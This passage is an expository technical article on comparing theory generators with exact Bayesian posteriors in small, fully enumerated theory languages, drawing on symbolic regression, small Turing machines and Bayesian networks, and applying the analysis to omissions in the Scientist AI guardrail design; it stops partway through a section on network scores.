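# Checking a theory generator against exact posteriors in small, fully enumerated theory languages

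## Theories, posteriors and what a generator can leave out

A theory generator is a model or program that proposes explanations of data, each with some probability. It may be a neural network that generates causal graphs, a language model prompted for hypotheses, or a search procedure that writes short programs. The proposals usually go to a separate scorer, which weighs them against the data and makes predictions from the ones that fit. Even a perfect scorer cannot give weight to an explanation that the generator never proposes. Such omissions are generally hard to check for because nobody has a complete list of the possible explanations. In a small enough language of theories, however, a researcher can list every theory, compute its probability given the data, and compare the results with the generator's output.

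### The exact posterior

A theory language is a set of rules that fixes which hypotheses count as theories. Examples include a grammar for arithmetic expressions and the set of all causal graphs on five variables. Many languages contain infinitely many theories, so listing them also requires a size bound, which is a limit on the number of symbols, operators or variables in a theory.

Three quantities then determine how much belief each theory deserves. The prior, $P(\tau)$, is the probability of theory $\tau$ before the data $D$ come in. The likelihood, $P(D \mid \tau)$, is the probability that the theory gives to those data. The evidence is the sum of prior times likelihood over every theory in the language $\mathcal{M}$. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the probability of the theory given the data:

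$$P(\tau \mid D) = \frac{P(\tau)\,P(D \mid \tau)}{\sum_{\tau' \in \mathcal{M}} P(\tau')\,P(D \mid \tau')}$$

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use this form for any countable set of theories. The numerator involves only the theory in question, but the evidence, in the denominator, is a sum over all theories. The posterior is therefore exact only if that sum covers the whole language rather than a sample.

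For example, someone picks a set of whole numbers between 1 and 16 and draws two members at random with replacement, getting 4 and then 16. Suppose the language contains four theories about the set, each with a prior of 1/4. If a theory's set contains both numbers and has $k$ members, the probability of these draws under that theory is $1/k^2$, so smaller sets make the draws more probable.

| Theory | Members | Likelihood | Exact posterior | Posterior if nobody proposes "multiples of four" |
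|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiples of four | 4 | 1/16 | 0.51 | – |
| Powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8, 16) | 5 | 1/25 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Even numbers | 8 | 1/64 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| All numbers | 16 | 1/256 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

The size bound matters even in this example. If the language allowed two properties joined by "and", it would also contain "powers of two that are multiples of four", a set with just three members (4, 8 and 16) and a likelihood of 1/9, higher than any in the table. A bound of one property excludes that theory. The posterior is therefore exact only for a given language, size bound and prior.

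### An average over the theories on the table

The scorer's main purpose is usually to predict things such as whether 12 is in the set. Three of the four theories include 12, and their posterior probabilities add up to 0.67, which is the predicted probability that 12 is in the set. This is the average of the four theories' answers (1 for yes, 0 for no), weighted by their posteriors.

A scorer that depends on a generator takes the average over the proposed theories only. Call that set $S$. For an answer $y$ to a question $x$, the prediction is

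$$P_S(y \mid x, D) = \sum_{\tau \in S} w_\tau\, P(y \mid x, \tau), \qquad w_\tau = \frac{P(\tau)\,P(D \mid \tau)}{\sum_{\tau' \in S} P(\tau')\,P(D \mid \tau')}$$

If the generator leaves out "multiples of four", the weights become those in the last column of the table, and the probability that 12 is in the set drops from 0.67 to 0.33. The scorer still has the correct prior and likelihood for every theory it received, and the correct odds between those theories. "Powers of two" is 2.56 times as probable as "even numbers" with or without the missing theory. The scorer's figures therefore show no sign of the omission. If the generator had left out "powers of two" instead, the probability that 12 is in the set would have risen to 1, because all the remaining theories include 12.

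The size of the error follows from a line of algebra. Let $m$ be the share of the exact posterior that belongs to the omitted theories, $p_S$ the average prediction of the proposed theories and $p_O$ the average prediction of the omitted ones, each weighted by the posterior. The exact answer is $(1-m)\,p_S + m\,p_O$, so

$$p_S - p_{\text{exact}} = m\,(p_S - p_O)$$

In the example this comes to $0.51 \times (0.33 - 1)$, or about −0.34. The size of the error never exceeds $m$, and the error is zero whenever the omitted theories agree, on average, with the proposed ones. The same omission can therefore cause a large error on one question and none on another. For example, all four theories put 8 in the set, so the answer about 8 is right no matter which of them is missing.

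Statisticians have long dealt with a version of this problem in variable selection, which means deciding which of $d$ candidate predictors belong in a regression. Each subset of predictors is a model, so there are $2^d$ models. When that is too many to list, a common approach is to run a random sampler over the models and renormalise over the ones it visits, which is the formula for $P_S$. *A Bayesian binomial regression model with latent Gaussian processes* (2020) uses such estimates and warns that missing the high-probability models can bias them significantly. *Inferences in Bayesian variable selection problems with large model spaces* (2011) found such bias in a problem with 35 predictors (about 34 billion subsets) for which the exact answers were available. Renormalising worked about as well as counting the sampler's visits to each model for finding the single best model, but it could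 badly distort the probability that a given predictor belongs in the model, which is a sum over many models.

The evidence is mixed. *Bayesian Variable Selection on Model Spaces Constrained by Heredity Conditions* (2013) reports a similar test, with every model listed and scored, in which renormalised estimates came close to the true posterior while visit counts converged slowly. The two results are compatible, because renormalising causes little error when the unvisited models hold little of the posterior, and a large error when they hold a lot and differ from the visited ones on the quantity of interest. Without the exact answer, though, it is hard to tell which case applies.

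Some methods leave theories out on purpose. *Dynamic Model Averaging in Large Model Spaces Using Dynamic Occam's Window* (2014) builds on a method by the statisticians David Madigan and Adrian Raftery, who averaged only over models whose posterior probability exceeded a set fraction of the best model's, originally one twentieth. In the number example, "all numbers" survives that cut, at one sixteenth of the best theory's posterior, but would fall below it after one more draw of a multiple of four. A model dropped this way has already been scored, so its weight relative to the best model is known, whereas a theory that the generator never proposed has no score and may well be the best one.

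### Why the omission matters for Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montréal, are developing Scientist AI as a proposed alternative to AI agents. It is meant to explain and predict without pursuing goals, and to serve as a guardrail by estimating whether another system's action would cause harm. The design has separated proposing theories from weighing them since its first full description.

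In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a system with a world model, which generates causal theories to explain observations, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. A theory's prior probability falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to express it. Ideally, each answer averages over all possible theories, weighted by their posterior probability. This averaging is meant to make the system safer. If two theories explain the data equally well and only one implies that an action is harmful, a system that relies on the other misses the danger, whereas averaging over both gives the harm substantial probability. This protection works only if the average includes the theory that implies harm.

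Listing all theories is infeasible at the scale Bengio and colleagues have in mind, so they propose approximating the posterior with neural networks, including GFlowNets (samplers that learn to build objects with probability proportional to a given score). They also propose training the inference machine partly on synthetic data from the world model. If the world model never generates a theory, that theory contributes nothing to the synthetic data, and the omission can spread to the inference machine.

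Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 proposal that a generator can miss theories. They compare the search to a visually impaired person trying to find every mountain in the world with only an altimeter, where altitude stands for probability. Without visiting every spot on the map, the person can't be sure of having found them all. As a partial remedy, they would give the system all existing human theories as hypotheses, so that it at least doesn't overlook an idea scientists have already had. They suggest confidence intervals around the predicted probabilities for the lesser error of finding a mountain but getting its shape slightly wrong, but they have no equivalent for a mountain nobody has found. They also note that researchers have so far tried these methods only on narrow domains with short theories. That is a serious limit on the proposal, but short theories are also where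 an exact check is feasible.

The 2024 paper on Bayesian oracles by Bengio and colleagues explores a more cautious rule for guardrails than averaging over theories. When several theories fit the data equally well, an average gives them equal weight, so the incorrect ones can outweigh the correct one on whether an action is harmful. The paper's rule instead finds the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm, and uses that theory's prediction as a bound. This helps when the correct theory is in the minority, but not when it is missing from the set, because the maximum, like the average, covers only the available theories. The mathematical guarantees therefore require the true theory to be in the set with a nonzero prior. If a guardrail gets its theories from a generator, a true theory that the generator has no chance of proposing is excluded just as if its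 prior were zero.

### The Explainer and the Predictor

The most recent version, described in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), changes what the generator proposes. An Explainer proposes latent statements, which are claims about the world that the data do not directly settle, and a Predictor assigns their truth values. Summing over every possible latent statement is intractable, so the Explainer picks a small set relevant to the question, the Predictor samples which of them are true, and the system averages the resulting answers over several such rounds. The paper calls the Explainer "a computational-efficiency device, not an independent source of truth".

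Taken at its ideal, that description is correct, and for a reason that sets this design apart from a list of rival theories. For any latent statement $z$, true or false,

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, z)$$

The sum includes both the case where $z$ holds and the case where it does not, so no term is missing from a denominator. A Predictor with exactly correct conditional probabilities would give the same answer whichever statements the Explainer picked, or if it picked none.

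The Explainer is needed because real Predictors will not be exact. In the paper's example, a good proof sketch can justify much more confidence in a conjecture than the Predictor's direct guess. If the Explainer fails to propose the sketch, only the direct guess is available. Omissions can also do harm during training, because the Explainer's proposals help determine which unobserved facts the Predictor learns about. The design's one firm safeguard is that the Explainer must propose the statement "$x$ is true" whenever a question involves somebody's claim that $x$. Which other latent statements it proposes depends on what it has learned.

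Bengio and colleagues would presumably count the resulting error as a gap between the Predictor and the true posterior, which their training objective penalises and more computing power should shrink. That is a fair reply about the long run, but they assume this convergence rather than prove it, and they leave measuring the error at finite compute to future work. Their safety theorem also does not cover harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes, which include ordinary omissions. LawZero's public announcement of the paper, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), states the same limit more plainly. Calling the Explainer an efficiency device therefore settles where truth values come from, but not how much a particular Explainer misses or how much those omissions change the answers.

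*The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, goes further. It argues that the generator can sometimes produce misleading arguments without harm, provided that a neutral estimator evaluates them, and compares the pair to a powerful but untrusted prover and a limited but trustworthy verifier. The comparison works well for bad proposals but less well for missing ones. A verifier that receives no proof does not accept the theorem, which is a safe default. A probability estimate has no such default. In the number example, one omission lowered the answer to 0.33 and another raised it to 1. The overview also describes a system that averages over two theories, A and B, when both fit past observations equally well. If the generator proposes only A, the average is A's prediction.

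The economics paper *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) analyses persuaders who deliberately influence an audience by proposing models of past data. The audience finds a model more compelling the better it explains those data, and the persuader does not have to falsify anything. This audience is not an ideal Bayesian scorer, so the result does not carry over directly, but it shows that choosing which explanations to put forward is itself a way to influence people.

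### What "coverage" means

A generator should have coverage, the usual word for how much of the exact posterior, or of the set of theories consistent with the observations, it reaches. Coverage can be measured in several ways. The word also has related meanings that are easy to confuse with this one.

In statistics, coverage usually refers to intervals. A method that produces 90% credible intervals (ranges that should contain the unknown quantity with 90% probability) has good coverage if, over many cases, about 90% of them contain it. A generator can do well on this measure while missing most of the theories, because the intervals do not change if the missing theories make the same predictions about the quantity as the proposed ones.

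The 2026 paper also uses "coverage" in two other senses. A Predictor has "semantic coverage" if it does not confidently rule out the intended meaning of a question, unless the data justify doing so by deduction. "Safety-query coverage" requires that questions bearing on harm receive at least a set share of the weight in training. A Predictor could satisfy both while its Explainer kept omitting the same plausible cause.

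### A language small enough to list

Bengio and colleagues suggest inspecting samples from the Explainer as one way of testing their assumptions about latent facts. Samples show what a generator proposes, but finding what it leaves out requires something to compare them with. In a small enough language, with a bound on theory size, we can list or sum over every theory and compute the exact posterior for a fixed prior and likelihood. We can then give the generator the same data and language, and check for theories with a sizeable posterior that it rarely or never proposes. In the number example, a generator that stopped at three theories would miss 51% of the posterior.

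Variable selection already works this way when there are few enough predictors. *Reversible Jump MCMC With No Regrets* (2026) describes computing how well each candidate model accounts for the data, averaged over the model's parameters, and combining the results with the prior to get exact probabilities. These are the "gold-standard baseline" for judging samplers. The same procedure works for a neural generator if all the theories in its language can be enumerated.

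The comparison cannot show whether the true theory lies outside the language. Bengio and colleagues note that if it does, then under suitable conditions the posterior concentrates on the available theories that come closest to the truth in a precise statistical sense. A generator could match that posterior perfectly even though both are wrong about the world.

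## Listing every program and equation up to a size bound

An enumeration starts with the shortest theories the grammar allows and works up to the size bound. Many of these theories are written differently but mean the same thing, and the posterior depends on how we count them. We can see why in a Boolean language small enough to list by hand.

### Fourteen expressions, six functions

The language has two inputs, x and y, each either 0 or 1, and the operators NOT, AND and OR. The size of an expression is its number of nodes (inputs and operators), and the bound is three. The expressions with one node are x and y, and those with two are NOT x and NOT y. Ten expressions have three nodes: NOT NOT x, NOT NOT y, and the eight ways of joining two inputs with AND or OR, such as x AND y, y AND x and x OR x. These 14 expressions compute six different functions.

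Suppose each expression has a prior weight of $2^{-\text{size}}$, and we observe that the output is 1 when both inputs are 1. This rules out NOT x and NOT y, which output 0 for those inputs. The other 12 expressions compute four distinct functions.

| Function | Spellings | Total weight | Posterior, all spellings | Posterior, shortest spelling only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | x, NOT NOT x, x AND x, x OR x | 7/8 | 7/18 (0.389) | 2/5 |
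| y | y, NOT NOT y, y AND y, y OR y | 7/8 | 7/18 (0.389) | 2/5 |
| x AND y | x AND y, y AND x | 1/4 | 1/9 (0.111) | 1/10 |
| x OR y | x OR y, y OR x | 1/4 | 1/9 (0.111) | 1/10 |

The fourth column divides each function's total weight by the sum of all four, 9/4. The last column counts each function once, using its shortest spelling as the canonical form. Both columns are correct posteriors, but for different priors. The function x has the most spellings, but counting them all slightly lowers its posterior because the three extra spellings are long and add only 75% to its weight, while the second spelling of x AND y doubles the weight of that function. The choice matters more under a flat prior. If all 14 expressions had equal weight, x would get 1/3 and x AND y 1/6, but if all six functions did, each of the four survivors would get 1/4. A generator's output has to follow the same convention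 as the posterior it is compared with.

As in the number example, the posterior depends on the size bound. Allowing a fourth node adds 26 expressions and eight functions, three of which fit the observation: "always 1", x OR NOT y, and y OR NOT x. With every spelling counted, the posterior of x falls from 7/18 to 7/22. At larger bounds, the longest expressions hold most of the prior, because the number of expressions eventually grows about fivefold with each extra node while the weight of each one only halves. A prior that favours simple theories at every bound must reduce the weight of each expression faster than the number of expressions grows.

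### From tree shapes to a ranked list of equations

Symbolic regression is the search for an equation that fits some data when both its form and its constants are unknown. Most methods search at random. *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression* (Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira, 2022) instead lists every equation in one variable with complexity up to ten, where complexity is the number of nodes in the equation.

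The method begins with empty tree shapes. It writes out lists of the digits 0, 1 and 2, where each digit is the number of arguments a node takes. Variables and constants take 0, operators such as "inverse" take 1, and operators such as "plus" take 2. From left to right, each node fills one open place in the tree and opens as many new places as it has arguments. The list is a valid tree if the open places run out at the last digit and not before. Of the 81 possible lists of four digits, only [1,1,1,0], [1,2,0,0], [2,0,1,0] and [2,1,0,0] are valid trees.

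The next step is to fill each shape with every combination of symbols that take the right number of arguments. Bartlett and colleagues use eight symbols: the variable $x$, a free constant, inverse, and the two-argument operators $+$, $-$, $\times$, $\div$ and power. The shape [2,0,1,0] can be filled in $5 \times 2 \times 1 \times 2 = 20$ ways, and the four shapes together in 62. Allowing any of the eight symbols in each of the four positions would give 4,096 combinations. Up to complexity 10 there are 5.2 million valid trees.

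Many of the listed formulas are the same equation. $\theta_0 + x$ and $x + \theta_0$ differ only in order, and a polynomial may appear both factorised and multiplied out. Free constants create more duplicates. For example, $\exp(\theta_0)\,x$ and $\theta_0^2\,x$ are different formulas, but they usually give the same line once fitted. $\theta_0 + \theta_1 + x$ has a redundant constant, so the method replaces it with $\theta_0 + x$. After repeated searches for such patterns with SymPy, a computer algebra library, 134,234 distinct equations remain, of which 119,861 contain constants to fit.

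SymPy misses some duplicate equations. This only wastes time in a search for the best equation, but a posterior meant to count each function once will count a function twice if its duplicate is missed.

Next, an optimiser searches for the constants that make the data most probable. A single run can get stuck at a local maximum, so the method tries up to 30 random starting points and stops early once enough runs reach the same result. The guarantee of finding the best equation therefore depends on the optimiser as well as on the list of equations.

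Finally, each equation gets a score called its description length, which is roughly the amount of information needed to send someone the data by sending the equation and then the errors it leaves:

$$L(D) = -\log\hat{\mathcal{L}} + k\log n + \sum_j \log c_j - \frac{p}{2}\log 3 + \sum_{i=1}^{p}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\log I_{ii} + \log|\hat\theta_i|\right)$$

A lower score is better. The first term measures the fit, where $\hat{\mathcal{L}}$ is the likelihood at the best constants. The next two measure the equation's structure, where $k$ is its number of nodes, $n$ is its number of distinct symbols, and the $c_j$ are whole numbers that appear during simplification. The rest measures the information needed to write down the $p$ fitted constants $\hat\theta_i$. Writing a constant to more decimal places takes more information but improves the fit. The best precision depends on $I_{ii}$, which measures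 how sharply the fit worsens as the constant moves away from its best value.

Bartlett and colleagues applied this to 32 measurements of how fast the universe was expanding at different times. The lowest, and so best, score went to $\theta_0x^2$ as the equation for the square of the expansion rate, where $x$ is one plus the redshift (a measure of how far back in time we are looking). Its fit contributes 8.36 units, its structure 5.49 and its constant 2.53, about 16.4 in total. The standard cosmological equation, $\theta_0 + \theta_1x^3$, fits better, at 7.28, but its structure adds 12.48 and its total is 23.5, which puts it in 39th place. This is weak evidence against standard cosmology, because when data were simulated from the standard equation with errors as large as the real ones, it took about a thousand measurements for that equation to rank first.

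Desmond (2025) gives the score a Bayesian interpretation in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*. Up to a constant factor, $e^{-L(D)}$ approximates an equation's posterior probability, with a prior of $e^{-k\log n-\sum_j\log c_j}$. The gap between the two cosmological equations makes the simpler one about 1,240 times as probable under that prior. Summing $e^{-L(D)}$ over the whole list gives the denominator of the posterior.

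Desmond also reports using the full list to study gravity in galaxies. Nearly all the posterior probability went to equations in which the total acceleration levels off to a constant where the pull of visible matter is very weak. But data simulated from an equation without that property gave the same result. Although the list was complete in both cases, the data covered too narrow a range to reveal the true behaviour.

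### The cost of one more node

A full run at complexity 10 takes roughly 200 CPU-hours. Desmond estimates that even far greater computing resources would barely allow one more level of complexity. Bartlett and colleagues found that the time needed to generate equations and remove duplicates grows by a factor of about $1.5b$ per node, where $b$ is the number of symbols. With eight symbols, each extra node therefore makes that stage take about 12 times as long.

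Better algorithms have since raised the limit a little. Kronberger, de Franca and colleagues (2024), in *The Inefficiency of Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression*, replaced SymPy with equality saturation, which applies rewriting rules such as $a+b=b+a$ to build a compact record of many equivalent spellings. The program then keeps the spelling with the fewest constants, breaking ties by fewest nodes and then by a fixed ordering. It listed every expression of up to 12 nodes in 5 to 10 hours on a single processor core and found 1,083,803 distinct ones. Up to 10 nodes it found 80,407, while Bartlett and colleagues found 134,234 with nearly the same operators, so the earlier list probably contained many undetected duplicates. The new list also contains duplicates, because the program stops after a fixed number of rewriting rounds.

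Fitting the constants now takes more computation than listing the expressions. For one set of galaxy data, the fitting took about five days on 320 cores. Desmond plans to rewrite the original software and aims to reach a complexity of about 13.

Which functions fit under a given size bound depends on the operators. In *Optimal inflationary potentials*, Sousa, Bartlett and colleagues (2023) looked for the function that drove cosmic inflation, the proposed burst of rapid expansion in the early universe. They point out that $\tanh(\phi)$ has complexity 2 if tanh is one of the operators and 13 if it must be built from exponentials. More operators also mean more trees, and with their larger operator sets the practical limit was complexity 8 or 9. With just three measured quantities to fit, the prior largely decides the ranking. According to Desmond, the function ranked first under the structural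 prior was $\exp(-\exp(\exp(\exp(\phi))))$, which is short but hard to justify physically. A prior learned from published theories of inflation favoured more conventional functions, such as $\theta_0(\theta_1 + \log(\phi)^2)$. With a complete list, trying a new prior only requires reweighting the functions, not refitting them.

These limits matter less when scientists already use short equations. For this reason, *The functional form of galaxy and halo luminosity and mass functions* (2026) applies the exhaustive method to functions describing how many galaxies there are of each brightness or mass. The formulas already in use there are quite simple, so a complete search of simple formulas is a sensible way to look for better ones.

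### What free constants do to exactness

An equation with a free constant is really a family of infinitely many theories. Its posterior probability needs an average over all of them:

$$P(f \mid D) = \frac{P(f)}{P(D)}\int P(D \mid f,\theta)\,P(\theta \mid f)\,d\theta$$

Here $P(\theta \mid f)$ is the prior on the constants of equation $f$. The list makes the sum over equations finite, but each term still contains an integral, which usually has no closed form.

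A common substitute for exact integration is the Laplace approximation, which treats the integrand as a bell curve around its highest point and uses the area under that curve. *Bayesian symbolic regression* (2025) states that the likelihood must have a sharp peak and the prior must be smooth around it. *Priors for symbolic regression* (2023) uses this approximation rather than the simpler Bayesian information criterion, which replaces the measured width of the peak with a penalty that depends only on the number of constants and data points.

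A coin shows how the approximation can go wrong. The theory is that the coin lands heads with probability $\theta$, with all values of $\theta$ from 0 to 1 equally likely beforehand. For a particular sequence of ten tosses with seven heads, the exact integral is 0.00076 and the Laplace approximation gives 0.00081, about 7% too high. For ten heads in a row, the exact value is 1/11, or about 0.09, but the approximation gives 0.79, nearly nine times the exact value. The likelihood is highest at $\theta = 1$, the edge of the allowed range, so half of the fitted bell curve lies over values that $\theta$ can't take. The other half is too wide, because the likelihood falls away from the edge much faster than the bell curve does. Such an error in one equation's weight shifts every other equation's share of the posterior.

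The description length further simplifies the Laplace formula by keeping only the diagonal terms $I_{ii}$, which ignores how the constants depend on each other. A ranking by description length therefore covers every enumerated equation structure but treats the constants only approximately. An exact posterior needs either integrals with a closed form (for example, an equation linear in its constants, with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior) or a language whose constants come from a finite list. The Boolean language has no constants, so its posterior is already exact.

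### Programs that may never halt

Programs raise a different difficulty because some run forever. No general procedure can determine which ones, so whoever enumerates the programs has to decide when to stop one that is still running.

The largest exhaustive runs use Turing machines, simple abstract computers that read and write symbols on a tape according to a table of rules. A machine with five states and two symbols has ten rules, one for each combination of state and symbol. Each rule writes one of the two symbols and then either halts or moves left or right into one of the five states, so it can take 22 forms. That makes $22^{10}$ machines, about 27 trillion. *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues, 2012) covered all of them, starting each one on a blank tape.

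A machine and its mirror image produce mirrored outputs, so one run serves for both. Using this symmetry and skipping machines with trivial first moves cut the list to 4/11 of its full length. Of the remaining machines, 42% had no halting rule. Others were identified as non-halting during the run because they had started moving endlessly along blank tape or repeating a two-step cycle. The computation took 18 days on 25 processors.

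The resulting table lists how often halting machines produce each string. With a uniform prior over halting machines, a string's share of the outputs is the evidence for that string, and the machines that produce it are its admissible set (the theories consistent with the observation). The machines produced 99,608 different strings, including every string shorter than 12 bits.

The table is not quite exact, because the researchers stopped each machine after 500 steps. A four-state machine that has not halted after 107 steps never will, but nobody had proved such a limit for five states. Soler-Toscano and colleagues ran a sample of 12.3 billion machines for 5,000 steps, and only 50 of them halted after step 500. They fitted an exponential curve to the halting times and estimated that the cutoff misses a fraction of about $6\times10^{-173}$ of halting machines. That estimate can't be right,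 because under such a curve the sample would have contained no machines that halted after step 500. Their sample supports a bound of about $1.8\times10^{-8}$ on the missed fraction, which is negligible for common strings but larger than the probability of the rarest string in the table, about $1.1\times10^{-9}$.

*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves, using the proof assistant Coq, that any five-state machine that halts from a blank tape does so within 47,176,870 steps. The proof enumerates 181,385,789 machines and decides whether each one halts. This result makes an exact table possible in principle. But no algorithm can compute the step limit for every number of states, so larger languages need a cutoff or a rule that guarantees halting.

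*Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) enumerates every program up to a length bound in a language with five instructions, runs each one on a fixed set of inputs and records the outputs. It quantifies the prior weight lost to the length bound and to programs that don't halt. It also avoids the problem with the prior in the Boolean example. Each added instruction multiplies the number of programs by five but divides each program's weight by about six, because the code has six symbols (five instructions and an end marker), so short programs dominate. The paper computes one set of weights from length alone and another that also penalises running time. It gets the posterior after several examples by intersecting the sets of programs that reproduce each one.

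### Merging programs that behave alike

Program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs from examples, has a standard way of shortening such lists. *Just-in-Time Learning for Bottom-Up Enumerative Synthesis* (2020) describes a search that keeps a bank of programs and combines them into larger ones. The search discards a new program if its outputs match those of a program in the bank on all the example inputs. For instance, a program that adds an empty string to the end of a text returns the text unchanged, so it never enters the bank.

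Researchers call two such programs observationally equivalent. *EcoSearch* (2024) explains why a search that tries programs in order of increasing cost can safely discard one of them. A larger program's outputs depend only on the outputs of its parts, so replacing a part with a lower-cost equivalent leaves those outputs unchanged. The search therefore keeps, for every program in the language, an equivalent one of equal or lower cost.

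That is enough for finding a program that works, but not for computing a posterior, because programs that agree on the observed inputs may disagree on the next one. In the Boolean example, x, y, x AND y and x OR y all give 1 when both inputs are 1. A search that merged them because they agree on that input would keep only one and could no longer average their predictions for other inputs. Programs should be merged only if they agree on every input we might ask about, which in that language means all four combinations of x and y.

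Discarding a spelling also discards its prior weight, along with the weight of every larger program that would have contained it. If the prior counts spellings, the solution is to keep counts instead of programs. Let $N_k(b)$ be the number of expressions with $k$ nodes that compute function $b$. For sizes above one,

$$N_k(b) = N_{k-1}(\text{NOT } b) + \sum_{i+j=k-1}\;\sum_{b_1 \circ b_2 = b} N_i(b_1)\,N_j(b_2)$$

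where $\circ$ is either AND or OR. For the function x at three nodes, the first term is 1 (NOT NOT x) and the double sum adds 2 (x AND x, x OR x), which matches the table. Two inputs allow only 16 functions, so the calculation never tracks more than 16 counts per size, even when the expressions themselves run into the billions. The posterior is still exact, although nobody has written out the list.

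### What complete lists revealed about heuristic search

Bartlett and colleagues tested several symbolic regression programs on 100,000 noise-free points from a standard benchmark. Their exhaustive search found $\theta_1\theta_0^{x^2}$ at complexity 7, and the fitted constants showed that the data came from a standard normal curve. PySR and DataModeler, two widely used programs, each ran for ten hours on 24 cores without finding it. In Desmond's later comparison, another program, Operon, found the curve in a longer form than necessary, with complexity 11. On the 32 cosmological measurements, PySR matched the best possible fits up to complexity 6 but found worse ones from 7 to 10.

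Desmond concludes that most such algorithms fail even on very simple problems, but this conclusion rests on one benchmark equation. Kronberger and colleagues ran a broader test of genetic programming, the most popular kind of symbolic regression, which keeps a population of equations and repeatedly recombines and mutates the better ones. They ran it 50 times at each length limit on data about water flow in rough pipes and the motion of galaxies, then compared the results with complete lists of expressions. It never found the best expression of up to 10 nodes or the best of up to 12.

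The results at the 10-node limit count more against genetic programming than those at the 12-node limit. Each run could evaluate at most 25,000 expressions. That is about 2% of the list of expressions with up to 12 nodes, so a random search without repeats would find the best expression in only about one run in 43. It is 31% of the list with up to 10 nodes, where the same random search would succeed in about 15 of the 50 runs, but genetic programming succeeded in none.

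One reason is that genetic programming often revisits equivalent expressions. On the pipe data, only 10% to 20% of the expressions that a run visited were distinct after simplification, and about half the expressions in any generation could be reduced to a single constant. Operon, a more advanced system, revisited equivalent expressions about as often. But the comparison favors the random search, which draws on a list that has already been computed and cleaned, and fits each expression much more thoroughly. When Kronberger and colleagues counted function evaluations instead of expressions visited, genetic programming reached moderately good fits faster. With a limit of 20 nodes, it also found longer expressions for the pipe data that fitted better than anything on the 12-node list.

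When there are too many equations to list, researchers can still test a search on equations they already know. *ERBench* (Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues, 2026) gives programs data from 1,000 hidden formulas and checks whether they return the right one, up to a constant shift or scale. Its "recovery rate" is the share of problems solved, whereas recovery can also mean the fraction of an admissible set that a generator finds. With default settings, PySR solved 29% and gplearn 5%. Operon solved essentially none, as did a reinforcement-learning method and a pre-trained transformer. In a separate analysis of physics equations, PySR recovered almost all of those with one to three operators and almost none of those with more than 13.

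ERBench also reports more favourable results for heuristics on easy problems. On 40 physics equations, an enumerative search recovered every one from as few as five data points per variable. PySR was close behind at 96.5%, and it recovered all of them with 80 data points per variable. A good heuristic can evidently recover small equations from clean data. The failures that Kronberger and colleagues found involve real measurements, where thousands of expressions fit moderately well but only about a hundred fit nearly as well as the best.

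Missing an equation changes a prediction more when that equation's prediction is further from the others'. The 150 best equations for the cosmological data are almost indistinguishable at redshifts below 1, where most of the measurements lie, but they diverge quickly above 1. PySR also keeps only the most accurate equation it has found at each complexity. The standard cosmological equation ranks below 800th by accuracy on the 32 measurements and is not the most accurate at its own complexity, so a search with this rule would discard it even after finding it.

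## Exact posteriors over causal graphs, by listing and by dynamic programming

Exact posteriors are easier to compute for causal graphs than for equations. Each graph can be written in only one way, so there are no duplicates to remove, and for common kinds of data the integral over a graph's free constants has a closed form. However, at around seven variables there are too many graphs to list. A recurrence that sums over the graphs without listing them extends the exact calculation to about twenty variables.

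### Bayesian networks and Markov equivalence

A Bayesian network describes how variables depend on each other. Its first part is a directed acyclic graph (DAG), a set of arrows between the variables that never form a loop. If an arrow runs from A to B, then A is a parent of B. The second part is a probability distribution for each variable given the values of its parents. The product of these distributions is the probability of a complete record:

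$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i\mid x_{Pa_i})$$

Here $Pa_i$ is the set of parents of variable $i$. If we read the arrows as direct causes, the DAG is the theory and the distributions contain its free constants.

Some DAGs, called Markov equivalent, fit every possible data set equally well. For example, a graph with an arrow from rain to wet pavement can produce any joint distribution of the two, and so can the graph with the arrow reversed. *Efficient Sampling and Structure Learning* (2018) gives the standard test: two DAGs are equivalent if they join the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders (places where two unjoined variables both point to a third). The chains A → B → C and A ← B ← C and the fork A ← B → C form one equivalence class, because in all three A and C are independent once we know B. The collider A → B ← C is in a class of its own, because its A and C are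 independent when we don't know B and usually dependent when we do.

Markov equivalent DAGs predict the same observations, much as different spellings of one Boolean function give the same outputs, but they are different theories because they predict different effects of interventions. For example, if rain causes wet pavement, hosing the pavement will not cause rain. In the doctoral thesis *Generative Flow Networks*, Deleu (2024) warns that arbitrarily picking one member of an equivalence class could lead to unsafe decisions. An exact posterior over DAGs gives each member its own probability.

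### Scores that factor by variable

The probability of the data under a DAG is an average over all values of its free constants. With suitable priors on the constants, this average is a product of local scores, one per variable, each of which depends only on that variable and its parents.

Viinikka and Koivisto (2020), in *Layering-MCMC for Structure Learning in Bayesian Networks*, use the two standard scores. BDe (Bayesian Dirichlet equivalent) is for variables that take a few distinct values. BGe (Bayesian Gaussian equivalent) is for continuous variables and assumes that each one is a weighted sum of its parents plus Gaussian noise. Both give Markov equivalent DAGs the same total score. Nikzad, Zhilkin and colleagues (2025) note in *Scaling Up Bayesian DAG Sampling* that the BGe model is the more restrictive of the two. BDe also works on continuous data once the values are sorted into bins.

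A common version of BDe, called BDeu, begins with $\alpha$ imaginary records spread evenly over all combinations of values. It then goes through the real records and predicts each value from the counts so far. For a variable with $r$ possible values, whose parents have $q$ possible combinations of values, the probability that the next value is $v$ when the parents have values $u$ is

$$\frac{\alpha/(rq)+n_{uv}}{\alpha/q+n_u}$$

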